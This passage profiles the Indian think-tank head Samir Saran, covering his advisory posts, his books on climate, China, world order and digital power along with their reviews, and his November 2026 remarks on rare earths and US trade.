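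The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting, has a network of over 700 experts in Global Future Councils, which it describes as "a time-bound think-tank". Saran belonged to the council on cybersecurity and later joined the one on geopolitics. The Forum's *Global Future Council on Geopolitics* lists him as co-chair with Mina Al-Oraibi, editor-in-chief of the Emirati newspaper The National, though ORF and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs both call him the chair. In an earlier term, the Forum listed him at the head of the council with Jane Harman, who chaired a US commission on defence strategy.

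The council has 20 members, including its co-chairs. Most come from think tanks, universities and the media, and a few from companies such as PepsiCo and the commodity trader Trafigura. They discuss how governments and businesses can strengthen collective security. The publications that the Forum lists for the council include one on five geopolitical questions for 2025, which grew out of conversations with council members. Saran probably contributed to it, since the Forum links to it from his profile.

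The Global Risks Advisory Board advises the Forum on its yearly Global Risks Report. Saran presented the main points of the 2025 report at Davos on 22 January 2025, including inequality, polarisation and climate change as severe and lasting risks, according to Digital Watch's *World in Numbers* (2025). This is his most visible known activity connected with his advisory posts, but it is unclear how much of the analysis was his. Older biographies also place him on the Forum's South Asia advisory board and its Regional Action Group, which ORF no longer mentions.

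Digital Peace Now was a Microsoft campaign against cyberattacks by governments. ORF's biography of Saran in April 2025 listed him as a member of the campaign's board, as does his World Economic Forum profile. Neither gives dates or makes clear whether the board ran the campaign or only advised it. Microsoft was one of the cyber commission's main backers, so it already had a link to Saran through that work.

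The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, lists Saran as a senior adviser who provides analysis and strategic advice on geopolitics, technology and economics. The firm helps companies enter and expand in markets across the Indo-Pacific, according to The Asia Group (2025). Consultancies normally pay people in such posts, but his terms are not public. The firm's profile of him is out of date in places, since it still describes him as a cyber commissioner, so it is only weak evidence that he still advises the firm.

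He also co-leads the firm's partnership with ORF. The two organisations announced India Innovates, a series of roundtables led by Saran and the firm's chief executive, Nirav Patel, where senior officials would meet policy experts and global investors. The partnership has clear benefits for a consultancy whose clients want to understand and meet the Indian government, because Saran runs a think tank that ministers regularly visit. There is no evidence that he has used ORF improperly for the firm's benefit. But of his outside posts, the one at the firm carries the most obvious commercial interest, and ORF's June 2026 biography of him omits it while listing his other main current posts. Readers of his views on trade or technology would have good reason to want to know about it.

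Saran is on the editorial board of the journal Global Policy, and he visited New Zealand in 2025 as a Prime Minister's Fellow, according to the Asia Media Centre's *Dr Samir Saran*. The cyber commission's profile listed him as director of a centre for peace and conflict studies at a police university in Jodhpur. The Asia Group lists the same post under a slightly different name, but ORF's current biography does not include it.

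Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI has a profile page for Saran, but it mentions no fellowship, appointment or project at Stanford. The page contains only a standard biography, almost word for word the one that Global Policy uses. Universities often make such pages for guest speakers, which may explain this one, but no record of an event was found.

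## Books, research and commentary

Saran's books are mostly about what India wants from the rest of the world and how India might get it. He wrote first about climate change, then about China and global governance, and most recently about technology companies.

### India's climate identity

In his doctoral thesis, Saran tried to explain India's positions in international climate talks. He thought they depended on how India sees itself, and he named six "developmental identities" that it holds at once: a poor country, a country in need of secure energy, an industrial economy, an entrepreneurial economy, a developing nation and an emerging one. He looked for these identities in semi-structured interviews and in news coverage, using media-content analysis (sorting and counting the themes in articles). He hypothesized that India struggles to handle its energy needs, development goals and climate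 change together because its policymakers have so much to accommodate.

He concluded that India's position lies in the middle of a "fluid triangle" whose sides are the country's ambition for global leadership, its wish to build an industrial and entrepreneurial economy, and its effort to deal with mass poverty. India's position moves as the triangle changes shape over time.

Saran argues that India is so keen to look like a leader that it "struggles to hide its poverty" at climate talks, whereas its critics accuse it of using its poor as an excuse to avoid promises on emissions. If he is right, India is likely to accept some commitments that look expensive for a country at its income level, because it values the status they bring.

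Saran turned the thesis into a short book, *India's Climate Change Identity*, with Aled Jones, the director of the institute where he had studied. Palgrave Macmillan published it as an e-book in November 2016 and in hardcover that December, with a 2017 copyright date. The book has separate chapters on media coverage, the personal choices of Indian experts and the government's official stance. Saran and Jones also consider what Narendra Modi's government might change. According to Cambridge Network, they pay particular attention to India's demands for "equity" and "climate justice", which roughly mean that the countries responsible for most past emissions should bear more of the cost.

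The method is better at showing how Indians discuss climate change than why their negotiators act as they do. Newspapers can regularly describe India as an emerging power even if no official has that in mind at the talks. The interviews help, but people are not always good at explaining their own motives. No independent review of the book is known.

Saran had used content analysis before, in *Re-imagining the Indus* (2011), an ORF monograph he wrote with Hans Rasmussen Theting on how leading Indian and Pakistani newspapers covered the rivers the two countries share. They sorted the coverage into political discourse, water governance, and people, practice and environment. They found that the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides the rivers, did not dominate the coverage in Pakistan. That is a little surprising, given how often politicians argue about it.

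His climate essays are more openly on India's side than his thesis. ORF and the journal Global Policy collected them in a 2015 e-book, *New Room to Manoeuvre*. He argues that India is an exception in the history of development, because it has to industrialise in a way no country has tried while also ending poverty, and that policymakers elsewhere should accept this. He separates India's "lifeline" needs from the "lifestyle" aspirations of its people. The distinction is useful because emissions from powering a village's first electric lights are much easier to defend than emissions from a second car. But it also makes India's case depend on how much of its future growth in emissions comes from meeting lifeline needs.

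### China's rise and India's chances

Saran wrote his next book, *Pax Sinica*, with Akhil Deo, a researcher at ORF. They trace the policy shifts that have defined China under Xi Jinping and ask what those shifts mean for India. The book came out in 2019, although the website of its publisher, Rupa, now gives the publication date as February 2025. Kewalramani (2020), in *Shifting Strands in the Global Balance of Power*, summarizes Saran and Deo as arguing that Chinese foreign policy since 2012 has aimed at "remaking the international order in its image".

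Much of Saran and Deo's evidence concerns the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing ports, railways, pipelines and other infrastructure abroad. *Pax Sinica*, a long and favourable review by Ganesan (2021), goes through it in detail. They argue that many of the projects made little economic sense and that China went ahead because it wanted raw materials, new trade routes, diplomatic support and ports that could one day serve its navy.

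The Maldives is one of their main examples. By 2018 China was behind an $800 million airport project there and a $400 million bridge to the capital, while India's interests were losing ground. In Europe, China invested in ports such as Piraeus in Greece, and Greece and Hungary later declined to back a European Union statement on the South China Sea. The authors also describe how the Chinese Communist Party pays to place its material in Western newspapers.

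Anita Inder Singh, a founding professor of a peace studies centre in New Delhi, agrees with much of this in *India's China destiny* but doubts the conclusions about India. She thinks the authors take the Indian government's line about its growing role "at face value". They seem to accept its forecast that India will become the world's third-largest economy and help shape the Asian century. Yet they also say India will need decades to catch up with China, and their comparisons of the two countries' economies and armed forces show how far behind it is. Singh also asks how India can offer Asia an alternative to China while staying out of the region's multilateral trade agreements.

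She also objects that Eastern Europe gets only about a tenth of Chinese investment on the continent, while the rest goes to rich Western European allies of the United States. Chinese money therefore does not buy loyalty in any simple way, although a modest investment may matter more to a small economy than to a large one.

Saran and Deo partly anticipate the point about India. They write that India must overcome its history of protectionism and live up to its professed values at home, and they concede that it is "not inevitable" that India will define this century's rules. These conditions are sensible but demanding, and the book's optimism depends on India meeting them. Neither author is known to have replied to Singh.

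### A new world order with Shashi Tharoor

Saran wrote his next book, *The New World Disorder and The Indian Imperative*, with the opposition politician Shashi Tharoor. Aleph Book Company dated it 2020, although The Week's *A blend of reality and reasoned optimism* (2019) reviewed it on 31 December. The book describes an international order that is losing support nearly everywhere, with Western countries afraid of Asia's rise, economic nationalism pushing back against globalisation, and strong leaders exploiting their citizens' grievances.

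Jamir (2020) sets out the argument chapter by chapter in *Review*. Tharoor and Saran see five crises in global governance, which they label legitimacy, representation, the collective, identity and sovereignty. They think the world's institutions need "re-forming", or rebuilding in a different shape, more than ordinary reform. Their main example is the United Nations, which still reflects the balance of power in 1945. They also think its selective intervention in humanitarian crises has damaged the legitimacy of the whole order. They call the organisation "intransigent" rather than indispensable or irrelevant.

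Two of the later chapters are on subjects Saran already knew well. In the one on climate and development, the authors describe a long dispute in which rich countries want to share the cost of climate change and poorer countries want the rich ones to pay for the damage they have done. Jamir complains that the authors explain this deadlock well but offer little that would break it. The other chapter is about the internet, which the United States shaped around open markets. The authors say that Edward Snowden's disclosures and the Arab Spring changed how developing countries saw that arrangement, and that China has since led the demand for more state control.

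Tharoor and Saran propose a larger role for India as an answer to the wider disorder. They cite its non-Western democracy and free market, its geography, its culture, its record in global governance and development, and its support for a fairer international system. Chattopadhyay (2021), in *Shashi Tharoor and Samir Saran, The New World Disorder*, describes this as a case for a "New Delhi consensus" to replace the Washington and Beijing models. Tharoor and Saran even suggest that India may be the only country able to write "an equitable ethic for a new international order", a line that Walia quotes with some doubt in *Rise of strongman politics*.

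Walia and Jamir both think India's domestic politics undercut the claim. Jamir lists the government's decision to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, a citizenship law that critics say discriminates against Muslims, and a possible national register of citizens. Walia adds the crackdown on student protests. Jamir also says the authors mention India's internal problems only in passing and hardly discuss minority rights or religious violence.

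Part of this criticism is unfair, since parliament passed the citizenship law in December 2019, when the book must already have been at the printer. According to Walia, Saran and Tharoor also argue that India should defend its secular character. But the broader objection stands, because they put democracy first among India's qualifications and so needed to examine the state of that democracy with some care. Tharoor, as an opposition politician, was well placed to do so.

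Chattopadhyay instead objects that the authors' opening list of important events from 2016 to 2019 leaves out Modi's 2019 re-election. He thinks it belonged there because it led to a more enterprising foreign policy.

### The Raisina anniversary volume

Saran edited *Raisina Chronicles* with S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister. Rupa gives the publication date as 18 March 2025, not 2024. That date is more believable than the one it gives for *Pax Sinica*, because Governance Now printed an extract three days later in *Celebrating a decade of the Raisina Dialogue* (2025). The book collects short pieces by people who have spoken at the conference, including Modi, Israel's Benjamin Netanyahu, Rwanda's Paul Kagame and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres.

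The editors' introduction best explains what they want the conference to be. They say that most international forums focus on the richest billion people, while Raisina serves the interests of the other seven billion and so gives food security and jobs as much attention as war. They also defend Indian foreign policy, writing that India spoke up for the many countries worried about the economic effects of the war in Ukraine, and softened those effects on its own people by contesting a narrative that served one region. Throughout this passage they use "we" to mean India, which is natural for a foreign minister but more awkward for the head of an independent think tank.

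Parichha, in *Proclamation for the Future*, praises the book warmly. Chintan Girish Modi, reviewing it for the Business Standard, found it useful and accessible but disliked its "congratulatory tone". He noticed that hardly any contributors discuss what has gone wrong in ten years or what the organisers could do better. Some contributors are critical, such as two researchers at Carnegie Europe who write about the European Union's neglect of the Global South, but none of the criticism he describes is of Raisina.

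He also pointed out that the book has no contributors from India's neighbours, including Pakistan, China, Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka. This is awkward for editors who say they welcome voices that other forums ignore. Poor relations with India might explain the lack of Pakistani contributors, but hardly the lack of Bhutanese ones.

### Technology, and the count of five books

Saran's newest book is *GeoTechnoGraphy: Mapping Power and Identity in the Digital Age*, which Penguin's India Viking imprint published in March 2025. His co-author, Anirban Sarma, directs ORF's Centre for Digital Societies. Saran and Sarma use the title word for the way geography and technology are coming together and changing who holds power. They ask whether democracy can survive when a few technology companies have so much power.

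*GeoTechnoGraphy* is Saran's fifth book, according to his recent biographies. ORF's July 2024 biography credited him with four books, as did a Lowy Institute profile that lists his 2019 and 2020 titles. ORF Middle East's 2026 biography credits him with five and lists *GeoTechnoGraphy* first among his latest publications. *Raisina Chronicles* came out in the same month as *GeoTechnoGraphy*, but the biography counts the books he has written separately from his editing. Penguin's author note still gives the number as four, presumably because it leaves out the book it promotes.

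| Title | Written or edited with | Publisher and year | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Re-imagining the Indus* | Hans Rasmussen Theting | ORF, 2011 | Research monograph |
| *New Room to Manoeuvre* | None | Global Policy and ORF, 2015 | Collected essays |
| *India's Climate Change Identity* | Aled Jones | Palgrave Macmillan, 2016 | Book |
| *Pax Sinica* | Akhil Deo | Rupa, 2019 | Book |
| *The New World Disorder and the Indian Imperative* | Shashi Tharoor | Aleph, 2020 | Book |
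| *GeoTechnoGraphy* | Anirban Sarma | India Viking, 2025 | Book |
| *Raisina Chronicles* | S. Jaishankar | Rupa, 2025 | Edited volume |

Only four of these are clearly full-length books that he wrote, so the biographies must include another work in their count. The fifth is most likely the 2015 essays, because he wrote them all and they came out as an e-book, but it could be the Indus monograph. None of the biographies lists all five.

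Saran's clearest short statement of his views on governing technology is *2 experts on the 'design flaws' in today's era*, an extract that the World Economic Forum published in April 2025. In it, Saran and Sarma (2025) argue that the dominance of big technology companies has produced an under-regulated era of "capitalism on steroids". They blame the present tensions between technology, geography and society on flaws in the system's design. They do not want to replace the market, and think companies can still innovate for profit while giving priority to privacy, safety and ethics.

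Qadri, in *An 'Unputdownable' Guide to Digital Power*, describes how the book applies this to artificial intelligence. Saran and Sarma worry that AI leaves less room for people to intervene and makes it harder to hold anyone liable, especially when a system acts on its own. They also discuss "safe harbour" rules, which protect platforms from liability for what their users post, and compare how countries protect personal data. They give a lot of space to the European Union's data protection law and cite Singapore and Hong Kong as places that try to balance privacy with national development. In December 2025, ORF published a commentary by Saran in Marathi on how ready India is for the age of AI.

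Qadri admires the book but objects to its use of Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist who predicted that conflict after the Cold War would follow the lines between civilisations. He thinks treating borders as irrelevant is dangerous, because people who identify mainly with a like-minded group across many countries may slide into tribalism and ethnic violence. The danger is real, but it is not obvious that Saran and Sarma welcome it. By Qadri's account, they spend much of the first chapter on how social media divides communities and turns them against each other. Neither author is known to have replied.

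### China and American trade in November 2026

Saran also comments often on the news. In November 2026 he gave an interview to the Indian news agency ANI, which published two stories from it on the 10th, a week after the American midterm elections.

In Webindia123's *China represents a clear and present danger*, Saran said that China's strength in rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, comes from refining. By his figures, China does 90% of the world's refining, while the ore comes from many countries. He wants India to do the same, following the example of the oil refinery at Jamnagar in western India, which he said had made an energy-importing country "a heavyweight in the energy business". He asked whether India could become the world's largest or second-largest refiner of rare earths within ten years. He expects China to obstruct Indian manufacturing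 but does not think it can stop India's growth.

The comparison has some problems. China also mines most of the world's rare earths, so a new refiner would find it harder to get ore than an oil refinery does to get crude. The two countries he named as sources, Bolivia and Argentina, are much better known for lithium. Jamnagar is a major exporter of refined fuel, so it is a reasonable example, but the complex belongs to Reliance, his former employer and ORF's largest donor.

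He was more patient about the United States. In the second story, Webindia123's *India may get a better trade deal*, he said domestic elections rarely change a country's foreign policy and that he did not expect American tariffs or trade policy to change. He saw President Trump's threats as part of a loud negotiation. "We can wait it out till we get the right deal," he said, though he added that India would have to adjust to whatever Washington decided.

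These views are in some tension. If American trade policy is not going to change, India may gain little by waiting. American importers pay the tariffs, but Indian exporters can lose sales or have to cut their prices in the meantime. His advice makes more sense if he means that the general policy will stay the same but individual countries can still negotiate better terms. India's large market would help it negotiate, but American negotiators also want India to open that market.
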